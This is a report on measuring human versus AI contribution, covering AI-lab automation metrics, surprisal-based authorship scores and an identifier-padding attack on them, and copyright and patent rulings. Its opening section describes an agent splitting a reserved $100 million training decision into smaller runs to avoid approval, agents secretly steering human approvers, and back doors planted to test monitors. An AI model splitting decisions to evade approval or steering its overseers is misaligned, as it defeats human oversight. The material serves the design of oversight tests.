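Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish automation levels for direction-setting in each category of task, because an average can hide a line of research that involves no people. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every project, or all ten in two projects and six elsewhere. Only in the second case could AI systems be improving AI with no person doing any of the steps. Pistillo and colleagues would flag those two projects and also ask how much computing power agents can use without approval.

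For authorization, companies would list the decisions they reserve for people and report any that an agent made anyway. A reserved decision could be split into smaller ones that the list doesn't cover. For example, if a person must approve any training run over $100 million, an agent could launch 20 runs of $6 million each. The rule would therefore need to add up related runs, as some customs rules do for goods that arrive in separate shipments.

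The list also doesn't show whether people decide anything. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor in 86% of cases. A person who approves whatever an agent proposes is much like a reviewer who is there only so that a firm can call its output human-reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers reject. The test should also include sound proposals, since an approver who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

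They propose a similar test for reviewers. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week, or one or two of every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. This share is another volume ratio, and it would halve if agents split the same work into twice as many transcripts, even though the reviewers did the same work. Planting flaws avoids this problem because it tests what reviewers catch.

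A company could test its review process by planting 200 flaws, such as a hidden back door in a code change. If the automated monitors caught 180 and people caught 4 of the remaining 20, the other 16 would get through, a miss rate of 8%. American regulators already use tests like this. Airport security officers see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows.

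The results need separate figures for monitors and people. If the monitors improved until they caught 199 of the 200 planted flaws and the people caught none, the overall miss rate would fall to 0.5%. That would be good for safety, but people would contribute nothing to the review. Companies could also plant easy flaws to improve their scores. Pistillo and colleagues concede that tests plausibly overstate real performance, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

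These tests would be much harder to satisfy by relabeling than a count of approvals, because a new job title doesn't help a reviewer find a back door. But they measure something narrower than the human share. If a reviewer catches every planted flaw, that shows the review is real, but it doesn't show how much of the research people did.

### Publishing figures with known faults

OpenAI raises several of these objections itself. It describes its measurements as preliminary and says that data on the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how the amount relates to research progress. It says its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 partly because they had more computing power. It also expects the tasks AI does worst to take up more of researchers' effort and hold back the rest, as in the weak-link models. Over the six months before the September report,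 people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

The company published anyway, to inform the public and to encourage other laboratories to do the same. It also thinks the law should require companies to track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Anthropic gives similar reasons for publishing, and plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and check the figures.

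Caveats tend to get lost when these figures are repeated. Two days after OpenAI's September report, the company's finance chief used the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). The essay kept the point that people set the priorities but left out the warnings about measurement. The State of AI, a newsletter, describes a viral post that misstated Anthropic's 80% of code as 80% of engineers. Companies also have reasons to favor different figures for different audiences. A company that sells coding tools can truthfully tell customers that AI writes 90% of its code and tell a regulator that AI runs none of its research autonomously.

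From August to October 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers. This speedup is much smaller than one might infer from reports that AI writes 90% of code or that code output has risen eightfold.

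Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through, and conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough.

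The case for publishing is still strong. Without Anthropic's figures, nobody outside the company would know that the share of work Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, or have a definition to dispute. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended that the law require companies to report automation levels. If legislators agree, they could also require the underlying counts, including merged lines, scripts, idle time and duplicate runs, so that outsiders could recalculate the shares under a different definition.

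## Scores for the human part of an AI-assisted text

An AI laboratory has records of who submitted each line of code, but a teacher marking an essay usually has only the finished text and perhaps the student's prompt. Detection software estimates whether a machine wrote a text, but many people now write with AI help, so a yes-or-no answer is of little use to the teacher. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate how much of a text comes from the person.

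### Surprisal

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. Researchers can use the same probabilities to measure how unexpected a finished text is to the model. The surprisal of a token is

surprisal = −log(probability the model gave the token)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has 6.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

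Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn this into a measure of the human share. They calculate a text's surprisal once without the person's prompt and once with it. If the prompt supplied much of what the text contains, the text is far easier to predict after the model has seen the prompt. The score is the fraction of the surprisal that the prompt removes:

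score = (surprisal without the prompt − surprisal with it) ÷ surprisal without the prompt

A text that has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it scores 0.6, the fraction of surprisal that the prompt removes. In a sample of real chats, one user pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person. The user had supplied most of the content, and the result scored 0.93. A 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 0.16.

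When a text's prompt is unavailable, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum human share. They assume that, given any plausible prompt, the text's average surprisal would be at most a fixed value, which they set at 0.55 nats per token for one model. The estimate is 1 − 0.55 ÷ the text's average surprisal without the prompt. An article that averages 1 nat per token without the prompt gets 0.45, and one that averages 2 nats gets 0.73.

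### The evidence for the score

Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 examples each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models write new versions from prompts that contained less and less of the original: the full text with a request to polish it, then a summary, a title, and (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The scores generally fell with each step, as they should.

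Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of these texts and picked the text in each pair with more human contribution. Their majority choice matched the score 96% of the time. But the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the figure overstates how well the score would work in close cases.

Asking for a formal, informal, vivid or objective style barely changed the results. The ordering also stayed the same when one model measured text written by another, which matters because many companies keep their models' probabilities private. Attempts to inflate the score by telling the model to choose rarely used words or to mimic human writing had little effect.

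Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the comparison of prompts on 30 news items with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The average score was 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for summaries, 0.54 for titles and 0.49 for subjects. So a person who supplies only a subject of about four words gets nearly half the maximum score. Much of that score probably comes from the request for a news article, because without a prompt the model has no information that the text will be one. The scores can rank prompts, but reading 0.49 as "49% human" would be badly misleading.

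The order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in all these tests a prompt with more information also reflected more human work. A score that measured only information, not contribution, would pass too. Amin and colleagues set out to vary the information while keeping the contribution fixed, which is the same idea as the invariance test for relabeling and restructuring.

### Eight random identifiers

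Amin and colleagues took prompts that gave only a title, added eight random identifiers unrelated to the article's subject, and told the model to include them word for word. They call this "specificity padding". The identifiers included a made-up dataset name, a measurement of 244.6 ms and a protocol code, PX-7A9-A11.

The test covered 300 news items with each of seven models, or 2,100 cases. On a scale of 0 to 1, articles with identifiers scored on average 0.13 to 0.27 higher, depending on the model, than articles the same model wrote from the plain title. The score rose in 2,040 of the 2,100 cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average went from 0.55 to 0.75, above the 0.71 for a prompt that summarized the article's key ideas.

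Those comparisons involve different articles, so the researchers also ran what they call a context-swap audit, in which the text never changes. They appended a line containing the eight identifiers to an article and scored the result three times, changing only what the evaluating model saw as the person's prompt. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompt that the evaluator sees | Score of the same text |
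|---|---|
| Title request with the matching identifiers | 0.68 |
| Title request with other identifiers in the same format | 0.43 |
| Title request alone | 0.17 |

Showing the matching identifiers raised the average score by 32 to 51 points across the seven models, and raised the score in all 2,100 cases. Identifiers with the right format but wrong values produced only part of this gain. The remaining 16 to 29 points came from exact copying.

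When the identifiers were inside the article instead of at the end, hiding them from the evaluator lowered the average score by 51 to 84 points. Articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.85 when the full prompt was on record and 0.15 when only the title request was. A company that logs everything sent to its model and a teacher who sees only what the student typed could reach opposite verdicts on the same essay because their records differ.

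The results for 600 scientific abstracts were similar, with a swing of 43 to 47 points. The estimate that needs no prompt failed too. Adding eight identifiers raised it for all 300 articles tested, from 0.36 to 0.68 on average.

### Why the identifiers count for so much

A text's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's share of the text's surprisal. Length and importance don't affect the weights.

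Amin and colleagues give the example of an article whose body carries 400 units of surprisal and scores 0.40. Someone adds a string of identifiers that carries 100 units. The model can copy the string from the prompt, so this part scores 0.95. The whole text then scores

(0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.51

The identifiers account for a fifth of the surprisal and raise the score by 11 points. If the evaluator isn't given them in the prompt, the identifiers' own score drops to about zero and the text scores about 0.32.

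Random strings affect the score so much because a model can't predict them. Fluent AI prose has a surprisal of about 1 nat per token, while a random code has several. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimate that the eight identifiers carried about half of the surprisal of a text of more than 200 words, so showing or hiding them moved the score by about half of its scale.

The weighted average also predicts that padding won't help a polished human draft. Such a draft already scores about 0.85, close to the score of the padded part, so averaging the two changes almost nothing. In the tests, padding raised scores by 14 points for texts written from a title or subject, where the person had contributed least, and by zero for polished drafts.

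By the same arithmetic, a person can get less credit for the same words depending on where she writes them. Suppose a reporter writes a paragraph that carries 100 units of surprisal, to go with the same 400-unit AI body. If she puts the paragraph in the prompt and the model copies it, the article scores 0.51. If she types it into the finished article instead, no recorded prompt helps predict it, and the article scores about 0.32. Xie and colleagues define the score for text as the model produced it, so anyone who used it on edited articles would need another way to count the edits.

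Amin and colleagues accept the objection that the identifiers are information the person supplied, and they note that in a laboratory protocol an identifier might be the most important thing on the page. They call it irrelevant in a news story, because it changes no event, claim or argument. If someone defines contribution as all the information in the prompt, the score is correct, but it doesn't measure what a teacher or publisher wants to know. Xie and colleagues themselves warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and they expected that more sophisticated attacks might appear.

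The attack is also conspicuous, since any editor would notice a code like PX-7A9-A11 in a story about a city council. Subtler versions that required two unusual words or one three-word phrase raised the score by only about 3 points, and replacing a few words with rarer synonyms after the article was finished usually lowered it. So with the methods tried so far, cheating can't raise the score much without leaving visible traces.

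Ordinary prompts contain plenty of text that is hard to guess but easy to copy, such as names, quotations and product codes. Someone who pastes a press release into a chatbot and asks for an article would get credit for every name in it. Ignoring names and numbers wouldn't solve this, because scientists would also lose credit for their own measurements. Amin and colleagues suggest publishing which passages earned the credit, so that a reviewer who sees that eight product codes earned half of it can discount them.

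### Two histories behind one transcript

The researchers also prove a limit on any method that uses only the transcript (the recorded prompt and the final text). In their example, one person works out the claims of an article and asks a model to polish them. Another person has an AI system produce the claims and write the prompt, then pastes that prompt into a second chat. The transcripts are identical, but the second person contributed almost nothing.

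Suppose two people have identical transcripts, but the first person's contribution was 80% and the second's was 0%. A method that uses only the transcript must give both the same score. A score of 40% is wrong by 40 points for both, and any other score is wrong by more than 40 points for one of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the highest and lowest contributions that fit the transcript. Choosing the score at random doesn't help.

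The possible error grows with the amount of human work a transcript appears to contain. A better language model can't reduce this error, because learning which history behind a transcript is more common doesn't establish which one happened.

If 95 of 100 students wrote their own prompts, a method that assumed they all did would still give a good average for the class. It would be a poor basis for accusing or clearing one student, and Amin and colleagues say that scores of this kind shouldn't be decisive evidence about an individual. Their proof covers the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often students launder prompts. The problem can also arise without cheating, because companies often add their own instructions and retrieved documents to a user's request, and a score computed from the full record would credit these to the user.

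### Who set the requirements

Both scores ignore how a text developed. A student may type every word of an essay after an AI system has proposed its thesis, and another may decide everything and use the system as a typist. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, use this contrast to motivate CoTrace, a program that works through a conversation in four steps:

1. A language model lists what the conversation is meant to produce, such as a day's itinerary, and splits every message into small actions.
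2. It extracts the requirements for each product, such as a rest stop after lunch, and records which actions introduced, changed or removed them.
3. It rates how strongly earlier actions influenced each requirement. This includes indirect influence, as when the AI system's draft prompts the user to ask for something new.
4. The program adds up the ratings for each speaker, with separate totals for shaping the goals and for carrying them out.

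Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI systems did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and 96% to 99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed more as the goals became more specific. The human share of the work could therefore be put at three quarters or almost nothing, depending on whether goal-shaping or execution is counted.

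CoTrace is less exposed to rare strings than the surprisal score because it is based on what people ask for, not on how predictable their words are. But users could still inflate their share by adding pointless requirements. Under CoTrace's published criteria, a requirement must be explicit, binding and easy to check, and "Include the code PX-7A9-A11" meets all three. If six of a conversation's ten requirements come from the user, the user's share on a simple count is 60%. Adding eight such codes would raise it to 14 of 18, or 78%.

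The proof about transcripts also applies to CoTrace. If a student asks one chatbot for a list of requirements and pastes it into another, CoTrace cannot detect that the requirements came from a machine.

### Silent agents

The results also depend on the kind of software people use. Kim and colleagues compared chats with logs of agents, which can act without first discussing what they're about to do. They also ran simulations in which one AI system played the user and another the assistant, on the same tasks in both settings:

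| Share of requirements from the AI system | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, writing | 33% | 5% |
| Real conversations, data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Real conversations, planning | 38% | 18% |
| Simulations | 43% | 25% |

The real conversations come from different people and different collections, so they may also differ in other ways. In the simulations, the only change was a rule requiring the chat assistant to send a message before each action.

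Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. Some of that difference may be real, since the simulated chats ran longer (17.0 turns against 13.7) and gave the assistant more chances to make suggestions. But CoTrace counts only goals that someone states in the conversation. If an assistant writes "I'll look for hotels near the station" and the user doesn't object, CoTrace counts that as a requirement from the AI system. If an agent silently searches for hotels near the station, it has made the same decision, but CoTrace doesn't count it. An AI system that explains less could therefore increase the measured human share even if the user decides less. The researchers could test this by having silent agents list their decisions afterward and adding those to the count.

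In another set of simulations, Kim and colleagues let the simulated user give vague hints instead of clear instructions, and the AI system's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70%. The share should rise in this case, because a user who leaves the details open has contributed less.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced their usual judge, GPT-5.2, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model found about 2.7 times as many requirements in the same conversations and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Larger alternatives agreed better with GPT-5.2. The researchers also corrupted up to 30% of the judge's labels at random, which changed the AI systems' share of goal-shaping by less than a percentage point. This suggests that random errors, which tend to cancel out, have little effect, but it provides little reassurance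 about a judge that consistently splits requirements more finely or favors one speaker.

Some human work does not appear in the conversation. One participant in a small user study asked the AI system for travel ideas, picked from the list, and found that the scoring program did not count the choice.

### What process records add

Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about who contributed what to a document need evidence of how it was produced. They list as evidence authenticated logs of the conversation, revision histories, and content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file.

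Such records rule out some possible histories. In the earlier example, the transcript was compatible with any contribution from 0% to 80%, so the worst-case error was at least 40 points. If a revision history showed the student building the argument over three evenings, and this put the contribution at 50% or more, the range would narrow to 50% to 80% and the worst-case error could be as low as 15 points.

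The record must be complete, because the range widens again if a student exports only the flattering half of a conversation. Even a log of every keystroke can't rule out that someone copied text by hand from a phone, although that takes more effort than pasting.

Records can also show mistakes that aren't visible in the finished work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a tool that turns the record of a research project into a short report that lists human and AI contributions to important decisions in separate columns. Such a report can show, for example, that an AI system ran experiments before anyone had agreed on their design. However, the researcher chooses the report's attribution style and privacy level before the tool writes it. Readers who wanted to verify the columns would still need the project record.

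### Several shares from one record

A complete record doesn't determine how to count. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, describe how 13 climate scientists wrote a report on Atlantic Ocean currents with an assistant based on Google's Gemini models. The software kept all 104 versions. Several human shares follow from that history:

| What the share counts | Human share |
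|---|---|
| Sentences in the final report with no counterpart in the AI draft | 58% |
| Content of the revisions, by Gemini's own estimate | about 75% |
| Revisions that scientists made by hand | about 20% |
| Sentences of the AI draft that the scientists removed | 6% |

Buck and colleagues describe the 58% as new human work. Yet the assistant generated about 80% of the revisions, usually on a scientist's instructions, so it probably typed many of the sentences in that 58%. Whether those sentences count as human work depends on whether the score measures ideas or wording. The researchers tried to separate the two with Gemini, which estimated that AI supplied only 25% of the revised content, but they call this estimate exploratory because they can't easily validate it.

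The sentence count also leaves out important edits. The scientists lowered the draft's confidence that human activity had weakened the currents from "medium" to "low". Buck and colleagues rank this among the two most consequential corrections, but a sentence with one changed word still matches the draft by theme, so it doesn't count toward the 58%. By contrast, splitting sentences would raise the figure. Of the 288 final sentences, 168 had no counterpart in the draft. If an editor had split each of those in two, the human share would have been 336 of 456, or 74%.

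*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed index for audio description, the narration that makes videos accessible to blind people. Thirty beginners edited AI drafts while the software logged every change. The index compares the final narration with the draft on wording, timing, playback and voice. The beginners' contribution averaged 33% for poor drafts and 7% for good ones.

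Much of that difference is real. The beginners took about 31 minutes with poor drafts and 14 with good ones, and the index tended to rise with the time they spent (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match). But the designers chose the weights, and wording and timing each count for 45%. If an editor rewrites a clip from scratch but leaves its timing, playback and voice unchanged, the index still assigns at least 55% of it to the AI system.

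Deletions count as human contribution. If an editor deletes 40 of the 60 equal-length clips in an AI draft and leaves the other 20 untouched, the human share is 67%, although the AI system wrote every remaining word. If the AI system had produced only those 20 clips, the share would have been zero for the same narration. The editor did some work in the first case, but a company could raise its human share by having its AI system write redundant clips for someone to delete. Authenticated logs wouldn't prevent this, because every deletion would be genuine.

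Do and colleagues recognize that a small edit can take more thought than a large one. Most deletions in their study removed repetition and needed little judgment, while correcting a rotation from 45 to 90 degrees in an origami tutorial changed one number but required watching the video carefully. They suggest giving more weight to edits that follow signs of thought, such as replaying the video.

### Credit and responsibility

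Even when people agree on what happened, they may disagree about how to score it. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students act as teaching assistants and review the same student's conversation log with CoTrace. Both saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave the student 0 and the other kept the original grade of 100. Two evaluators are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but more detailed logs couldn't have resolved this one, because it was about what students are allowed to do. Copyright officials also apply their own standard, under which prompts alone don't make someone an author.

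Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that contribution traces provide evidence for such decisions but can't settle them. Ye's main example is peer review. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML banned AI use for some of its reviewers, used hidden prompts to catch violations, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Detecting AI use this way doesn't show which judgments a reviewer delegated. One reviewer might adopt an AI system's criticism after checking it and be able to defend it, while another submits objections that they can't explain. Ye proposes that institutions name the judgments that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. This would establish who is responsible but wouldn't measure the human share, because a person can answer for a judgment that came entirely from an AI system.

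Ye also points out that people change their behavior when someone keeps a record. In a study of Chinese newsrooms that Ye cites, journalists used AI widely for drafting and translation but hesitated to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. If a log can reduce the credit people get, they have reason to use a private chatbot and paste in the result. An employer could then have a complete, authenticated log from the approved software and still not know whether the employee or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

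## Human authorship in copyright and patent law, and human-made labels

A copyright examiner usually has to approve or refuse an application based only on the finished work and whatever the applicant chooses to reveal. The U.S. Copyright Office handles about half a million applications a year. When a work contains AI-generated material, its examiners ask which elements a person determined, register those, and require the applicant to disclaim the rest. They don't calculate what percentage of the work is human.

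### Registering part of a work

American copyright protects only what a human author created. It covers the expression of an idea and not the idea itself, so a writer can own a particular paragraph about a lonely robot but not the idea of one. The author needs only a little creativity, and the amount of effort doesn't matter.

Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it. In the market-report example, the analyst who wrote 10% of the words could register her own sentences, and perhaps her arrangement of the AI system's passages, but not the passages themselves. If she had written 90% of the words, she would get the same kind of certificate, but her rights would cover more of the report. Splitting sentences or buying the draft through a contractor wouldn't change what she could claim, although she would need to know that the contractor's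 draft came from an AI system.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) that existing law could handle AI. People keep their copyright when AI assists their creativity rather than replacing it. They also have rights in their own work if it remains perceptible in an AI system's output. But prompts alone didn't give users enough control to be the author with the technology generally available at the time.

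To illustrate the point about prompts, the Office had an AI system draw a cat. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists details the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression. The picture also contained a human hand that nobody requested.

Like the customs test of "name, character, or use", this one has no minimum quantity, and examiners apply it case by case.

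### Thaler and Allen

Two lawsuits have tested the Office's position. The first began after Stephen Thaler applied to register an image and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, holding that a work's author must be a human being. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

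Because Thaler had credited the machine, the ruling didn't settle how much a person must contribute to count as the author of an AI-assisted work. Munck Wilson, a law firm, expects the second lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, to address that question.

Jason Allen entered at least 624 text prompts into Midjourney, an image generator that returned four pictures each time, or about 2,500 in all. He chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it, and the result won a state art competition. His 2022 copyright application didn't mention AI, and the Copyright Office learned of Midjourney's role only because the picture had attracted national press coverage.

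The examiner agreed that Allen's retouching was new creative work and offered to register it if he disclaimed the underlying image. Allen refused, so the Office denied registration. He also wouldn't disclose his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector may work hard but doesn't become the painter. The Office also cites a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears, which produced four quite different rabbits, several with upright ears and one missing an ear. It argues that a person whose words lead to such different pictures can't have determined what any of them looks like.

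Allen replies that photographers own their lucky shots and that artists have always used accidents. The Office accepts that chance alone doesn't rule out copyright. But in the 1884 Supreme Court case that extended copyright to photographs, the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and the light. Allen, by contrast, described the genre, tone and composition he wanted, and the Office says he never claimed to have specified details such as the number of figures or the colors of their dresses.

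The Copyright Office cites rulings that judges should decide whether a work is creative by looking only at the finished work, not the labor behind it. But the finished work alone can't establish who created which part. The examiner had to ask for Allen's prompts and the original Midjourney image because the final picture doesn't show whether he or the software chose the dresses.

Allen's case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The law firm McBrayer had expected a ruling by the end of September. If Allen loses, he can presumably still register his retouching, since the Office says a disclaimer would have been enough.

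### A piece of American cheese

In January 2025 the Office registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, had made it in ten minutes. Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, describes the steps:

1. Keirsey prompted a model for a surreal face with spaghetti hair and chose one of the three results.
2. He then used inpainting, in which the user marks a region of the picture and the model regenerates only that region. He did this more than 35 times, adding a third eye, melting cheese and an upper body.
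3. Invoke's software stored each accepted change as a separate layer, along with the settings he had used.

The Copyright Office rejected the application in August 2024 and then reversed itself. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, reports that the Office had reviewed a video of the whole process and found enough human authorship in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. The registration doesn't cover the material itself, and Invoke says it never claimed the individual regenerated segments. A rival could presumably copy the melting cheese into another picture, but couldn't copy the whole composition.

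Invoke had wanted to find out how low the threshold was. Patry thought the changes were slight, and Winshel concluded that the threshold is not high.

Allen therefore got no rights in the Midjourney image despite writing hundreds of prompts, while Keirsey got some rights in his image after ten minutes of work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI and copyright, calls the distinction between ordinary prompts and prompts typed during inpainting artificial, and argues that any minimally creative selection or arrangement should count, whatever the method.

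The Copyright Office has a reasonable basis for treating these two pictures differently. When Allen changed his prompt, Midjourney produced a new set of images, and the Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. But Keirsey's earlier choices stayed in the picture while he worked on the next region.

That answer may not work for newer image models. A user can now type "add a third eye and leave the rest alone" into a chat window and get roughly what Keirsey got by marking the forehead first. The person makes the same decision either way, so a sound test should treat both cases alike, even though only Invoke's method leaves 35 layers to show an examiner. The Office's lawyers noted in January 2026 that the Allen case doesn't concern models that can edit this way.

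The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI. These totals are a poor measure of the human share of each work. An applicant can register a picture after retouching one corner or after painting all but one corner, and a disclaimer as brief as "some preexisting material" can be enough.

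### A ruling from Beijing

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court took a different view of prompting in *Li v. Liu*. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

The court held that Li was the author. Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the model's parameters, and adjusted them after seeing the first results until one picture matched what Li wanted. The judges treated these choices as Li's own intellectual contribution and the model as a tool.

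The US Copyright Office would probably class most of those choices as ideas. It also treats picking one picture from many as a collector's approval, whereas the Beijing court counted it as part of making the work. What Li did was therefore enough to make Li the portrait's author in Beijing, but probably would not be in the US.

A court's ruling on whether an AI-assisted work has a human author doesn't measure the human share of the work, because policy goals can also influence the ruling. A court has reason to find an author if it wants to encourage people to use AI tools, and reason to find none if it worries about people claiming thousands of machine-made works.

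### Who conceived the invention

A US appeals court ruled in 2022, in another case that Thaler lost, that the inventor on a patent must also be human. The harder question is what a person must contribute to count as the inventor when an AI system helped.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first addressed inventions made with AI in February 2024. Under its *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024), examiners had to decide whether the human contribution was significant enough for a patent. According to the law firm Lerner David, at least one person had to have contributed significantly to each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent would cover), and the agency conceded that there was no bright-line test.

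That rule rewarded careful drafting. Suppose an engineer designs a valve and an AI system independently designs a spring for it. A separate claim to the spring would fail, because no person contributed to the spring's design. If the engineer's lawyer wrote one claim to the valve fitted with that spring, the engineer would have contributed significantly to the claim as a whole. The combined claim would be narrower, but it would include the AI system's spring in a valid patent without any further contribution from the engineer.

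In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew its 2024 guidance entirely. That guidance had borrowed its test of significance from a 1998 court case about joint inventors, and the agency now reasons that an AI system can't be a joint inventor because it isn't a person. Under the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), examiners apply the test of significance only to decide which of several people are joint inventors. For one person working with AI, they apply the traditional test of conception.

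Conception means forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for compounds that block a certain protein. It proposes 50 structures, she tests them, and one works. She had only a goal before the system answered, but now she can describe the compound exactly. The guidance doesn't make clear whether she conceived it. It classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and databases and accepts that they may generate ideas, but it requires the person to have conceived the invention.

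A human colleague who had proposed the 50 structures would have a strong claim to be the inventor and could sue for recognition, but an AI system can't. The agency also presumes that the inventors named on an application are the real ones, so an examiner will seldom have reason to ask. The chemist's claim may therefore go untested until a competitor challenges the patent in court, when she will need notebooks or logs to show what she knew and when.

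Some countries may let an applicant name a person and an AI system as joint inventors. If the applicant then files the same invention in the United States and claims the earlier foreign date, the guidance requires the US form to list only the person, even though the AI system's part in the invention is unchanged.

### Labels for readers and buyers

The Authors Guild has no examiners for its Human Authored mark and relies on authors to attest that their books qualify. The mark allows spelling and grammar checkers but only trivial AI text. Authors sign a license agreement, and the Guild lists certified titles in a public database. The Guild owns the mark as a trademark and can act against misuse, but it doesn't test manuscripts. Testing might not help much, because people can easily change the detection scores for AI-assisted text.

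A signed statement has some value, because an author who lies risks a lawsuit and a ruined reputation. But honest people also understate their use of AI. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes IBM programmers who were supposed to tag code written with an AI assistant but were reluctant to, in some cases because they feared embarrassment. The researchers also surveyed 155 IBM workers, who generally gave a person more credit than an AI system for equivalent work. Authors may well do the same when they judge their own books.

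IBM offers a voluntary questionnaire that produces a standard attribution statement. The questions cover how much work the person did relative to the AI system, what the AI system contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The statement also depends on people answering honestly.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, unless the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. A tool that only corrects the commas in a reporter's article is therefore exempt. An early draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, sorted content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted".

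Publishers have a separate duty to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. National authorities enforce both duties and can impose fines. Under the exemption for publishers, a newspaper could publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor had reviewed it and the paper took responsibility for it. The absence of a label is therefore weak evidence of human writing, although the rule is sensible for protecting readers from errors.

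Dubai's labels go furthest in describing how a work was made. Karim, Evans and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analysis of Dubai’s New Human-Machine Collaboration Classification System* that the emirate introduced two sets of icons in July 2025. One set shows the overall level of collaboration, from "All Human" to "All Machine", and the other shows the stages where people and machines worked together, such as ideation, data analysis, writing or design. The designers left out percentages because they thought these would be too difficult to standardize across such varied work.

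Dubai's government entities and the organizations that work with them must use the icons, and others may. The organization that made the work chooses which icons to use. Karim and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would be penalized for choosing the wrong ones.

The stage icons are more informative than a single yes or no, and splitting the work into more pieces doesn't change them. They are weakest at the boundary between stages. A ministry could have an AI system produce a 3,000-word outline for a 4,000-word report, have an official turn it into full sentences, and display the icon for ideation but not the one for writing. The Authors Guild had to remove outlining from its list of exempt uses for much the same reason.

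### A person in the loop

Some American lawmakers have tried to require human involvement instead of disclosing it. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts the bills and laws into four types:

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| A person must be involved | Virginia law (2025): AI can't make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement" |
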